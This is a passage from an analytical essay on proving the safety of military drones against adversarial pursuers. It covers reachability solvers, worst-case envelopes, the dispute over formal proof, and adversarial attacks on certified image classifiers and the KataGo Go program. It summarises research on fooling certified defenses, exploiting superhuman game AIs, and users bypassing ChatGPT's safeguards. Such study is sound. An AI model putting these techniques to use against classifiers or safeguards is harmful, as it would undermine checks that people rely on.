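The proof applies to the real swarm if the simplified model allows every move the real swarm could make. The proof then also covers every form of cooperation that the model can represent. However, the model gives the attackers abilities they don't have in reality. Because it no longer records a drone's position within a sector, a drone that has just entered on the near side might leave on the far side at the next step. With large sectors, the attackers may win from every state, so the defenders' safe set is empty. Smaller sectors correct this, but the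 model then has a large number of states again.

### Learning the value function

Other researchers still analyze the joint game, but without a grid. DeepReach, a method from 2021, trains a neural network to output the value of any state at any time. The training program picks random states, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation behind reachability analysis, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This avoids storing a value for every state, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's output is correct for states between the samples.

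*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens et al., 2025) adds simulated fights to this training. In half of them, a planner tries many random plans for the evader while the pursuer follows the network's current strategy. In the other half, the roles are reversed. The best results are then used to correct the network.

MADR was tested on a chase between two robots with limited turning ability, a problem small enough for a grid solver to provide a reference answer. The grid solver marked 7.51% of the test region as unsafe, and MADR marked 7.82%, so it was slightly cautious. DeepReach marked only 4.60%, so it missed at least 39% of the unsafe states.

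The researchers then played out chases from 100 states that the grid solution had marked as narrowly safe. Against a pursuer that used the grid solution, an evader trained with MADR lost 17 times and one trained with DeepReach lost 71 times. An evader that used the grid solution still lost 10 times, so even the grid solution needs a safety margin near the edge of the safe set.

The largest game in the study is a 1 s chase between two quadrotors, with 20 variables. Training took 5.4 hours on one graphics processor. The MADR evader lost at most 7 of 100 chases against each of four pursuers, but no reference solution exists for a game this large, so nobody knows how many it should have lost. In three-minute flights with real quadrotors, the pursuer was within capture distance for an average of 26.4% of the flight with an added rule for staying close, and 11.6% without it. In another test, a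 drone had to evade a human-controlled humanoid robot, which occasionally hit it with a knee. Teoh and colleagues leave formal safety guarantees to future work.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* studies a ten-variable game in which two cooperating pursuers chase one evader, a step toward a swarm. Against an evader that used a standard planning method, the learned pursuers succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 36% for pursuers that used the standard method. The learned pursuers caught the learned evader in 42% of trials. Again, there is no exact solution to compare these figures with.

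The paper's headline tests have 40 and 80 variables, but no adversary. The survey by Ganai and colleagues shows the same pattern in the highest number of variables each method had reached by 2024. The record was 112, for a method that considered no disturbance, while the highest among methods that faced an adversarial disturbance was 10. We can therefore infer little from the number of variables alone about how large an engagement a method can handle.

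Training in the gradient-free study took about an hour. The researchers also used the method to correct a badly tuned controller on a small model car. The car completed ten laps without a collision, whereas with the uncorrected controller it crashed three times in the first lap. The training included disturbances to allow for modeling errors, but nobody was trying to make the car crash.

### A faster grid

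*Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) keeps the grid and speeds up the solver. On a workstation graphics processor, the solver takes 9 ms for a game between two aircraft with limited turns, using 51 grid points per variable. A pursuit game with four variables takes 16 ms with 31 points per variable and 222 ms with 51. On a small computer built for robots, the two-aircraft game takes 29 ms and the 31-point pursuit game takes 54 ms. The solver's count of unsafe cells in the two-aircraft game differs from an established solver's by 0.04%.

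At these speeds, a drone could recompute its safe set in flight. If it measured a pursuer at 42 m/s instead of the expected 40, it could immediately calculate its remaining safety margin instead of relying on a table engineers computed before the mission.

Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the solver does not remove the curse of dimensionality. Adding two variables with 51 grid points each would multiply the number of cells by 2,601. A single copy of the values would then take about 70 GB, but their processor has 20 GB of memory.

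Their demonstration with several aircraft avoids this problem because the aircraft do not fight anyone. Six simulated quadcopters protect a 20 by 20 km area from wildfires in shifting wind. The program determines which quadcopter can reach each point first, and for identical aircraft one calculation covers the whole fleet. It takes 4 ms and would take about as long for 60 aircraft. Unlike fires, attackers would respond to the quadcopters' movements, so the program would have to solve a game between the two teams.

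### Certificates from sampled states

A learned value function can be wrong anywhere, so researchers check it afterward by sampling. They draw random states from the region that the function marks as safe, simulate from each one, and count the failures. If there are too many, they raise the value a state needs to count as safe and repeat the test on the smaller region.

The gradient-free study requires a failure rate of at most 1%, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. In the simplest case, where no simulation fails, this takes about 2,300 samples. If more than 1% of the region were unsafe, the chance of drawing that many states without a failure would be below

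0.99²³⁰⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹¹

The calculation is the same as for the 300 test sorties in the first section, but with more samples. The larger sample gives more confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but does not reduce the failure rate itself. In one of the study's tasks, two jointly controlled cars have to pass each other at a bottleneck. Of 100,000 simulated runs, 286 failed. The certificate still covered the entire region where the runs started, because 0.286% is below 1%.

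That may be good enough for cars that start at random, but an opponent who can choose where to start will look for the unsafe 0.286%. A certificate for a game would also depend on how the simulated opponent behaves. These solvers take the opponent's moves from the trained network, so a real opponent with a better strategy could win from states that passed the test. The certificate would therefore cover one opponent strategy and most starting states, rather than every τ as in the original claim.

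In a swarm, even a 1% failure rate matters: over 50 separate engagements, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%.

### More attackers than interceptors

Some limits remain however much computation is available. If 20 interceptors can each stop at most one drone, and 30 drones attack and all keep going, at least ten get through, so no algorithm can guarantee zero leakage.

Time sets a similar limit on weapons that can fire repeatedly. A gun that needs 5 s per target can stop six drones if they all come into range together and stay there for 30 s. Attackers can exploit this limit by arriving at the same moment.

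Decoys make it cheaper to saturate a defense. If nearly half of the incoming drones are decoys, as in Russia's reported plan for 2026, defenders who can't tell them apart need almost twice as many interceptors to be sure of covering every warhead, even if every interceptor hits. Misses raise the number further. If misses are independent, ten interceptors that each hit with a probability of 0.9 have only a 35% chance of stopping all ten drones in an attack. Assigning two interceptors to each drone raises the chance to about 90%.

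Defenders can still prove something useful, such as "if no more than 30 drones attack, no more than ten get through." Chen and colleagues define the game this way, so the attackers win if a preset number of them reach the target. But the proof then assumes a limit on the size of the attack, and such limits are among the least reliable assumptions, as the estimates of Russia's jet-drone production showed.

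### How large an engagement has anyone verified?

How large an engagement can be verified depends on how realistically the aircraft are modelled. If the aircraft have a minimum turning radius, the proofs cover only one against one. Three such aircraft need six variables even at constant speed, which is the practical limit for grid-based solvers. Learned solvers have handled two against one with ten variables and one against one with 20, but the evidence for those results comes from simulated and real chases rather than proofs.

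Proofs exist for whole teams if the players can turn instantly, such as the proof that five pursuers facing six evaders are guaranteed three captures. Pairwise matching would be practical for 50 against 50, so showing that the proof applies to real interceptors is harder than computing it for larger teams. Engineers could add a margin for turning, like the 150 m that the fleeing drone loses in a 5 s turn, but a larger margin reduces the number of attackers that a defender is certain to stop. They would also have to rule out attackers who jam or ram the interceptors, because a margin for turning can't cover those attacks.

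## How much a guarantee is worth as the envelope widens

Owners who don't know the enemy's machines can widen the envelope until it almost certainly contains them. Doing so shrinks the safe set, sometimes until it is empty. How much it shrinks depends on which opponents they add and which property has to hold.

### Why the safe set can only shrink

Take a narrow envelope *E*₁ and a wide one *E*₂ that contains every opponent in *E*₁ and perhaps some others. Suppose a starting state is in the safe set for *E*₂. Then some strategy σ keeps the guarantee from that state against every opponent in *E*₂. Every opponent in *E*₁ is also in *E*₂, so σ works against all of them too, and the state is in the safe set for *E*₁. In symbols:

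*E*₁ ⊆ *E*₂ ⇒ Safe(*E*₂) ⊆ Safe(*E*₁)

The same argument works for reachability analysis. A higher top speed gives the opponent new strategies and takes none away, so every state that was unsafe before is still unsafe. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) uses the version for discrete moves, in which deleting some of the environment's moves can't make a safe system unsafe.

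None of this depends on physics or computing power, so a better algorithm won't change it. The argument also applies to our own side. Any strategy a damaged drone can use was also available before the damage, so losing some of its commands can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it.

But widening the envelope doesn't always shrink the safe set. If the envelope already includes pursuers who fly straight at the drone at 45 m/s, adding all those who weave, feint or wait at the same top speed leaves the safe set unchanged, because flying straight is the pursuer's best tactic. Adding one pursuer at 60 m/s removes the guarantee at 1,000 m. The loss depends on the most dangerous pursuer added, not on how many are added, so owners who are sure of the enemy's top speed don't need to assume anything about its tactics.

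### The price of speed

The drone needs a head start of 20 + 60(*w* − 30) metres to survive for 60 s against a pursuer with top speed *w*, by the formula from the reachability section. The last column of the table gives the time it is certain to survive with a 1,000 m head start if the pursuer never gives up.

| Pursuer's top speed | Head start needed for 60 s | Certain survival time from 1,000 m |
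|---|---|---|
| 35 m/s | 320 m | 196 s |
| 40 m/s | 620 m | 98 s |
| 45 m/s | 920 m | 65 s |
| 46.3 m/s | 1,000 m | 60 s |
| 60 m/s | 1,820 m | 33 s |
| 86 m/s (310 km/h) | 3,390 m | 17 s |
| 167 m/s (600 km/h) | 8,220 m | 7 s |

For each extra metre per second of pursuer speed, the drone needs another 60 m of head start to keep its 60 s guarantee. It detects the pursuer at 1,000 m, so it loses the guarantee when the pursuer flies faster than about 46.3 m/s. The last two rows use the speeds of two existing machines, the P1-SUN and Quantum Systems' sprinting interceptor, so the drone has no 60 s guarantee against either.

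The owners can recover some of the lost coverage. To cover a 60 m/s pursuer, they need to detect him at more than 1,820 m or build a drone that flies faster than 43.7 m/s. If they extend the detection range by increasing only the power of the drone's radar, they need about 11 times as much power, because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. To cover a pursuer at 600 km/h, they would need more than 4,500 times as much.

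### Asking for the largest envelope

Ordinary verification checks whether a system satisfies a property within a given envelope. The inverse problem is to find the largest envelope in which the property holds. For the drone, if only the pursuer's speed is uncertain, that envelope is all pursuer speeds below 46.3 m/s.

That threshold, 46.3 m/s, is often more useful than a yes or a no. A "yes" at 45 m/s would not show how small the margin is. The designers can calculate the threshold without secret intelligence, since it depends only on their own drone, the length of the chase and the capture radius. Intelligence officers then have to judge whether the enemy can exceed it, which may be easier than estimating its top speed. If their estimate rises from 44 to 48 m/s, the designers can tell without repeating the proof that the guarantee no longer holds.

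Because the safe set shrinks as the envelope widens, a property that fails at 50 m/s also fails at every higher speed. A program can therefore quickly find the speed at which the property starts to fail by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Ten tests reduce a range of 30 m/s to about 0.03 m/s.

When two limits are uncertain, there may be no single largest envelope. The drone survives a pursuer with top speed *w* and endurance *T* if (*w* − 30)*T* is less than 980 m. The designers could therefore admit pursuers who fly at 60 m/s for 32 s, or pursuers who fly at 45 m/s for 65 s, and neither group contains the other. A pursuer with both a sprint mode and a cruise mode might fly at 60 m/s for 32 s, then continue at 45 m/s and catch the drone about a second later.

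Meira-Góes and colleagues compute every maximal set of extra moves that a controller tolerates. Their small introductory example has three such sets. Checking every possible set of extra moves is impractical, because the number of sets doubles with each additional move considered, so they turn the search into a controller-synthesis problem. Analysts can exclude moves that are physically impossible.

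The inverse analysis has been applied to models of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with a design flaw that caused overdoses, several of them fatal. The machine must never fire its X-ray beam unless a part called the flattener is in place. Models of the Therac-25 and the Therac-20 both meet this requirement when the nurse types the expected commands in the expected order. The analysis showed that the Therac-25 tolerates strictly fewer departures from that order, and the comparison exposed the software bug. With the bug fixed, the two machines were equally tolerant. Nurses aren't hostile, but a buyer could use the same comparison to choose between two drones that both pass at 45 m/s.

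### Guarantees that weaken gradually

The 46.3 m/s limit comes from requiring the drone to survive for a full 60 s. If the designers instead let the promised time depend on the pursuer's speed *w*, in m/s, they can prove that the drone survives for at least 980/(*w* − 30) seconds against any pursuer faster than 30 m/s. This guarantee has no upper speed limit, so it applies however fast a secret pursuer is, as long as the other assumptions of the chase hold.

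The drone's plan doesn't require knowing his speed either, because flying directly away is the best response at every speed. In many games, though, the best response depends on the opponent, so no single plan is best against all of them.

Surviving for 17 s is useful if the drone can finish a task in that time. If it needs 10 s to transmit its photographs, it can do so before any pursuer slower than 128 m/s (461 km/h) catches it. Guaranteeing delivery of the photographs instead of the drone's survival therefore nearly triples the limit on the pursuer's speed, which brings the P1-SUN inside the envelope. Unlike the old guarantee, the new one assumes that nobody jams the radio.

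Robust control already gave a guarantee that weakened in proportion to the disturbance. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) does something similar for a barrier function *h*. Instead of requiring *h* ≥ 0 under every disturbance, the method guarantees *h* ≥ *h*\*, where *h*\* is negative and falls as the largest disturbance δ grows. If the two tuning parameters α and ε are constant, the limit is

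*h*\* = −εδ² / 4α

Suppose *h* is a drone's distance inside a patrol line, and the strongest wind in the envelope can push it 2 m over the line. Wind that pushes twice as hard can then push it 8 m over. The drone's owners may tolerate that at a patrol line, but a drone that strays 8 m inside a pursuer's capture radius is lost, so a gradual guarantee on distance doesn't help there.

### Regret and unbeatable opponents

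When the best plan depends on the opponent, planners can use minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A plan's regret against an opponent is the difference between its result and the best result any available plan would have achieved against that opponent. The planner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a drone can leave after photographing two, six or ten sites, and it delivers its pictures only if it gets home. The table gives the number of sites delivered:

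| Plan | Slow pursuer | Medium pursuer | Fast pursuer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave after 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Leave after 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave after 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A worst-case planner leaves after two sites, which guarantees two. Minimax regret favors six.

If the envelope also includes a pursuer so fast that no plan delivers anything, all three plans have a worst case of zero, and worst-case analysis can't choose between them. The regret figures don't change, because no plan does better than another against this pursuer. Planners who use regret can therefore include unbeatable opponents in the envelope and still prepare for the others.

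In exchange, they give up the guarantee of two sites, because a drone that stays for six delivers nothing if the fast pursuer comes. The rule's choice can also depend on plans that nobody will use. If the designers add a plan that delivers nine sites against the fast pursuer and none against the others, the rule switches from leaving after six sites to leaving after two. Regret is a reasonable way to choose a mission plan, but I strongly doubt that it should replace a survival guarantee.

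### Properties without a pursuer in them

Some properties hardly depend on how the opponent moves. Suppose the drone must stay inside an area. If it needs 5 s to turn round, it travels at most 150 m in that time, so in still air it stays inside as long as it starts to turn 150 m before the boundary. This calculation doesn't involve the pursuer's speed, so the safe set is the same whether the pursuer flies at 35 m/s or 600 m/s. Another such property is that the drone stops working after a set time. Advocates of provable safety want computing hardware with both properties. A reader's comment on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) quotes the phrase "provably geofenced, time-limited" for such hardware.

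An opponent can still mislead the drone about its position. If its software relies on satellite navigation, a forged signal that is wrong by more than the margin can lead it across the boundary. The designers can prevent this by limiting the flight time. A drone that flies at 30 m/s with a tailwind of at most 15 m/s needs at least 444 s to get 20 km from its launch point. If a timer ends the flight before then, the drone stays within 20 km whatever signals it receives, but it can't fly missions longer than about seven minutes. The timer's clock must not take its time from the satellites, or the forger can set it back. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million is accurate enough, since it drifts by less than 0.1 s in an hour.

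Damage is harder to deal with. If a fragment destroys the timer, the drone must not fly on, so the designers can make the motor stop whenever the timer's signal does. From a height of 1,000 m, the drone would then travel about another 430 m horizontally if it fell without gliding, and perhaps 10 km if it glided on intact wings. The limit has to allow for the longer distance unless the drone has a device that forces it down steeply, which the same fragment might destroy. An enemy can also catch the drone in a net and carry it anywhere. No software can prevent that, so it is better to require that the motor and weapon never operate outside the area.

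Damage affects survival guarantees too. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, simulated a chase in which an engine failure halved the evader's maximum turn rate, from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. They had trained one neural network to give the safe set for a range of turn rates. An evader that switched to the set for its reduced turn rate began to flee at once and narrowly escaped, while one that kept using the old set continued toward its goal and collided with the pursuer.

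The failure had already put both evaders in an unsafe state, so the one that escaped had no guarantee and needed the engine to recover in time. The network's answers are also approximate. Still, a drone can measure a loss of its own turning ability, but not a pursuer's top speed, because a pursuer seen flying at 42 m/s may be able to fly faster.

The owners can at least take apart and test the hardware that own-side properties depend on. But these properties alone don't guarantee that a drone will complete its mission, since a drone that never takes off satisfies them all.

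### The dispute over proof

Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, who worked on technology security at the White House until 2025, wrote *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (Defense One, 2025). They argue that testing was adequate for machines with a finite number of failure modes, such as jet engines, but cannot cover every battlefield, cyberattack or manipulation, especially when an adversary is looking for the system's blind spots. They compare testing to checking a chain link by link, whereas a proof shows that the first link holds and that if any link holds, so does the next, however long the chain is.

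*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) similarly argues that people testing AI systems for hostile settings can never exclude the possibility that an adversary is better than they are at finding dangerous inputs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A good test record can also go out of date. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely and other drivers then start to treat it more aggressively, we can no longer infer its failure rate from those miles.

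The best evidence for Rajan and Ring comes from HACMS, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. Kathleen Fisher describes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* how researchers used formal methods to develop secure software on a quadcopter, and how Boeing's engineers then applied the same tools to the Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. DARPA subjected both aircraft to simulated cyberattacks. Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that verified components such as seL4, a small operating-system core, held up under sustained attack. The attackers were skilled and free to choose their methods, so this is much stronger evidence than a test against scripted intruders.

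Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. If proofs had removed all of that risk, the failure rate would have fallen only from 50% to about 40%. Dickson also concludes that confirming that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden backdoors, would take intensive and continuous physical inspection.

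The two sides broadly agree about what a proof is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls formal verification a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on formal methods, warns that guarantees are only as good as the model. Rajan and Ring also write that a proof begins with assumptions, such as how much force a chain must withstand. But they then say that a proven system will behave as intended in any conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined". That does not follow, because a chain proven to hold one tonne may break at two.

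The disagreement matters in their own scenario, in which China corrupts the sensor data of an air-defense system in the Taiwan Strait by exploiting an undiscovered flaw. If the flaw is a programming error, a proof could have ruled it out without assuming anything about the attackers' skill, because a proof about a program can cover every possible input. If China instead builds a decoy that returns the same radar echo as a missile, the software can work perfectly and still fire at the decoy.

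A commenter on Dickson's essay makes nearly the same distinction. The commenter thinks one can realistically prove that a program meets its specification under any attack on it, but not that it does no harm elsewhere, because that proof would have to cover everything that might go wrong in the rest of the world. Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers Dickson criticizes, replies in the same discussion that he wants to design systems so that adversaries "in a specified class" provably cannot break stated criteria, such as by making a system leak its cryptographic keys. The specified class is an envelope, and it works best for keys and software, where the designers know every channel through which the adversary can act.

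Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They recommend modeling people with what amounts to an envelope, which also suits an opponent well. They further suggest that if a model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong in any one step, a property proved for 60 steps should hold with a probability of at least 94%. That calculation doesn't apply to an opponent who discovers where the model is wrong, because he can make it fail on the first step.

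Tests also rest on assumptions, but a test can reveal an assumption that nobody knew they had made. For example, a pilot playing the enemy may dive at the drone and gain speed that a flat model doesn't include. Rechecking a proof based on that model would never reveal the omission, because the proof covers only the opponents that the designers described.

The UK research agency ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* program now funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated threat models, and a separate red team attacks each system. Ammann, who directs the program, expects that as computers do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The program's first applications are in cybersecurity, where red teams can attack software repeatedly before anyone relies on it, but a drone's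 designers can't test it against the enemy's newest interceptor beforehand.

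## Opponents who act just outside the envelope

When a drone's designers assume a limit on wind speed, their assumption has no effect on the wind. But an opponent who learns what they assumed about him has a reason to do exactly what the proof leaves out, and he will probably break whichever assumption is easiest for him to break.

The drone's escape from a 45 m/s pursuer depends on several assumptions all holding, each with a small margin. The pursuer could catch it by flying slightly faster, which may require a new engine and take a year, or by chasing slightly longer, which may require only a slightly larger battery and take an afternoon. If no pursuer has ever chased the drone for more than 60 s, that may only be because none has yet had a reason to.

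Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain why the risk assessment methods used for earthquakes and machine failures don't carry over to attackers. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker sees the ranking. He skips the top two because the defenders have prepared for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. He carries out the middle one, so the two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero.

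Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can use plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. The defenders expect B and concentrate on it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he switches to A the 40% of the time that it won't. By their figures, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, and splitting the defenses saves 576,000. The defenders' 60% estimate was correct, but they ignored what the attacker could learn before acting.

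*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) also found that the best way to divide a defense budget between sites depends on whether chance or an adversary causes the danger. Defenders may not know which they face, so *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models an attacker who may or may not be strategic.

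### A game in two stages

So far, the envelope has been fixed before the game begins. We can instead treat it as the designers' first move. They choose an envelope *E* and pay *k*(*E*) for the radar, speed and other equipment that the proof requires. The opponent sees *E* and chooses an action *b*. An action inside *E* gains him nothing, because the guarantee holds. An action outside it may gain him *G*(*b*, *E*), but costs him *c*(*b*). He therefore chooses the action *b*\* that maximizes

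*G*(*b*, *E*) − *c*(*b*)

and the designers, who lose *L*(*b*\*, *E*), choose *E* to minimize *k*(*E*) + *L*(*b*\*, *E*).

Suppose that capturing the drone is worth 100 to him, and that each of these departures would let him do it:

| Assumption | How he breaks it | His cost |
|---|---|---|
| He gives up within 60 s | Larger battery | 10 |
| He is alone | Second pursuer | 40 |
| He flies at 45 m/s or less | New engine | 150 |

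The opponent buys the battery, which lets his pursuer chase the drone for longer than the envelope allows. If the designers widen the envelope to cover faster pursuers, they spend money and still lose the drone. If they cover longer chases instead, he sends a second pursuer. He stays inside the envelope only when it covers both longer chases and a second pursuer, because the engine he would need for a faster pursuer costs more than the drone is worth to him.

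That changes if the owners buy more drones. Once he has developed an engine, it works against every drone with the same proof, so against a fleet of ten he could spend 150 to gain up to 1,000. Records from the years when there was only one drone would show no such engine.

Designers rarely know so precisely how hard it is for an opponent to violate each assumption. But they may be able to rank the assumptions by difficulty, and that is enough to decide which one to work on next.

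### How an opponent finds the boundary

An opponent may find a limit stated in published requirements. Otherwise, he can watch an exercise, measure the drone's speed by radar, and calculate the 46.3 m/s threshold as the designers did. If he captures a drone, he can run its software as often as he likes. He can also send cheap aircraft and note how the drone reacts. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) studies this kind of probing, by an attacker who sees only whether a filter labels each probe "legitimate" or "malicious".

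The guarantee itself can help an opponent. A certified image classifier labels an image and also reports a distance within which no change to the image can alter the label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses this distance to skip changes too small to succeed. It produced efficient, minimal changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

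But secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. The incomplete theorem in reachability analysis stood for 21 years even though anyone could read it, and an error in a classified proof with a dozen readers could easily last longer. Cryptographers avoid this problem by publishing the method and keeping only a key secret. The drone's designers can similarly publish the theorem and the solver and show the numbers only to cleared reviewers. However, the drone's owners can't replace a leaked top speed the way they could replace a leaked key. The secret numbers also contain the most doubtful assumptions about the opponent, so outsiders can't check them.

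Cryptography may eventually let outsiders check some properties of a system without seeing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes protocols that let auditors assess a model's accuracy or fairness without learning its internals, but it focuses on gaps in the assumptions behind those protocols. Verifying every calculation this way also wouldn't tell an auditor whether the enemy has a faster aircraft.

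### Certificates for the wrong answer

The best-known certified classifiers use randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. If *p*₁ is the probability of that label, *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up and σ the strength of the noise, no change smaller than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

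can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01, *R* is about 1.16. In practice the software estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values. Brightening every value by one step on the usual 255-step scale gives a change of about 1.52, which is outside the certified distance even though hardly anyone would notice it.

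*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploited this with a program that looked for smooth changes that make an image lighter or darker without shifting its colors much. The program also tried to make the network give hundreds of noisy copies of the altered image the same wrong label, so that the classifier would certify that label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the altered images received larger certified distances on average than the originals at all four noise levels (0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5, for example).

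On ImageNet, a set of larger images, the result was less clear. The average certified distances were almost equal at the lowest noise level, but at the two higher levels they were clearly smaller for the altered images, such as 0.38 against 0.61. A user who distrusted small distances might have caught some of the altered images. But Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each image, so a longer search might have done better.

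They also attacked a classifier whose certificates assume a limit on the change to each color value separately. With a limit of 8 steps out of 255, about 33% of the altered images received a wrong label with a certificate, while only about 28% of unaltered images received the right label with one.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, made the attack harder to see by altering only the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. They tested it on ImageNet against three certified defenses, using 100 correctly classified images for each model and noise level, and obtained false certificates with larger distances than the certificates for the original images. The attackers had full access to the models. A defense that first removes noise from the image resisted the attack best, and forcing a particular wrong label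 was harder than forcing any wrong label.

In all these attacks the certificates were true. The classifier gave the same label to every image within the certified distance of the altered one, but that label was wrong, and the unaltered image lay outside that distance. Cullen and colleagues point out that even a classifier that gives every image the same label can certify all of them. A military operator who takes a certificate as evidence that the label is correct may therefore be worse off than one who has no certificate.

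Researchers are also trying to make certificates faster to compute. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images by the standard method takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the certified distances and calibrates the predictions on sample images so that they are valid with high probability, but an opponent who chooses his own images can look for ones whose predictions are invalid.

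### Strong Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacking program could query a fixed copy of KataGo's network for its choice of moves in any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

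The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this trick and trained a new attacker, which learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. The new attacker trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

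Both attackers lose to human amateurs. Human experts can learn the ring attack and use it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defense:

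| Defense | New attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Uses a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
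| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the defender it faced, but it almost never won once that defender searched more positions. Defending against any one known attack took little computation, and in the nine-round series finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Even so, Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, because a defender has to stop attacks that nobody has found yet.

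Later experiments on other systems show a similar pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retrained a network that corrects errors in quantum computers and cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-playing programs closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although each defense had only one such test.

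*When Actions Disappear* (2026) comes closest to comparing a deliberate opponent with random failure. In its experiments, an adversary removed some of a player's available moves in small versions of poker and several other games. In one family of poker games, choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much harm as removing them at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The players did not recover with further training. If the ratio keeps growing with complexity, testing a large system against random failures will underestimate the harm an opponent can do.

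### What the experiments show about proofs

The classifiers' guarantee held, but the attackers left the envelope it covered. They lost little by doing so because the envelope's designers had measured changes in a unit that has little to do with what people notice. The same problem can arise with the envelope chosen for any proof.

KataGo had no proven guarantee. Its attackers made only legal moves, so a proof covering every legal move would have ruled out their attacks, but nobody can compute such a proof for a game with about 10¹⁷² positions. KataGo trained on an enormous number of games, but none against the opponents who could beat it. If anything, the Go results support the case for proofs over testing. They do count against trusting a drone whose proof depends on an unverified learned component, such as a network that has to detect the pursuer at 1,000 m.

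### Defenses that the opponent knows about

Designers can add a margin beyond the estimated bound. A pursuer who can do 45 m/s needs only 6% more thrust to pass the 46.3 m/s threshold, but 78% more if the designers cover everything up to 60 m/s. To cover those speeds, however, they must either double the drone's thrust or give its radar about 11 times the power. An opponent who knows the margin can therefore often beat it with fewer resources than the designers used to add it, or attack another assumption instead. Margins help most when the resources the opponent needs rise steeply, and when the designers start with the assumptions where adding a margin takes the fewest resources.

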